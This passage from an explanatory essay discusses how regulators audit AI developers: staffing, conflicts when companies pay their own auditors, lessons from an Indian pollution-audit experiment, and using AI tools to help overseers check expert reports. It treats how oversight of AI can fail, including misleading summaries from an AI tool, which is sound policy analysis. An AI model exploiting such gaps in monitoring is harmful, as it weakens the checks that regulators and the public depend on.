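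Regulators need skilled staff to use these powers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models under agreements with developers, says it has more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office said in 2025 that it had more than 125 employees, but these included lawyers, economists and administrators. OpenAI has several thousand employees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists, and suggest that private auditors should do most of the auditing under public supervision. New York's experience suggests that hiring more specialists would solve only part of the problem, since its department had a technology office to consult and seldom did.

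### Who picks and pays the auditor

Someone has to choose and pay private auditors. The energy company Enron paid its auditor large fees, and the auditor approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. Under Local Law 144, the employer also hires the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared whether each tool had "passed", and they found no published audit in which it failed a tool.

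The best evidence that it matters who pays auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied nearly 500 factories that were required to have pollution audits. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

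The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. AI auditors are also harder to check. A second technician can measure the same chimney, but METR's three scores show that two honest auditors could watch the same model do the same things and report very different numbers. Random assignment would work badly if only a few organisations were competent to audit a frontier model. Companies would also object to sharing secrets with an auditor they had not chosen.

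If a government chose the auditors, it could favour friendly companies or punish others. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because this keeps power over AI from concentrating in one place. They suggest that auditors should disclose their financial ties, wait before taking jobs with companies they have audited, and answer to a body that can withdraw their accreditation. This body would resemble the one that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. Brundage and colleagues also think other ways of paying auditors deserve urgent study.

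Even an evaluator that takes no fee depends on the company for permission to see its unreleased models, and a company that disliked one report could refuse access for the next. A law that guaranteed accredited auditors access would remove that threat. A company director could achieve something similar by asking for a multi-year contract that managers cannot end without the board's approval.

### Using AI to check the experts

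Some people hope that AI will reduce how much an overseer has to understand. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which governments need expert agencies to manage complex technologies, but courts, legislators and the public then struggle to understand what the agencies do. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during a Supreme Court case about air pollution rules, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

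Courts and legislators have usually responded by demanding more records and reasons. Caputo thinks this has made government slower and even harder to follow. The US Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to revise one limit on fine particles in the air, dealing with 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page introduction to the rule. An AI tool could search such a record, explain the technical parts and identify the assumptions behind the decision. The overseer could then question the substance of the decision instead of just checking that the paperwork exists.

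Caputo wants agencies to keep a file on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, tests and version changes, and to reopen a decision process when an update amounts to a change in the rule. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their tools properly. He says the tools would still need legal safeguards and testing in each field, and he considers it more speculative that AI could verify whether an agency's decision was right.

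But an overseer who can't judge an expert may be equally unable to judge an AI model. For example, an AI's fluent summary of a technical report could leave out the most important paragraph. Green's survey of human oversight found that officials tend to follow an algorithm's bad recommendations. In Carro's study, judges became no more accurate after questioning a single AI consultant. Caputo relies on audits, which again raises the problem of who audits the tool.

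These objections are weaker when the tool points the overseer to passages to check than when it gives a verdict. Suppose the bank director asks an AI tool to find places where the summary of the ninety-page report claims more than the appendices support. It lists 20, and she can compare each pair of passages herself. Even if 15 turn out to be harmless and she loses an hour on them, another might show that the team tested an older version of the model, which she could raise on Thursday.

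She will not know what the tool missed, though she could test it with planted faults, as she might test an auditor. She should also avoid a tool made by the company she oversees, and could run the report through models from two other developers. Even then, models trained on much the same text may overlook the same things.
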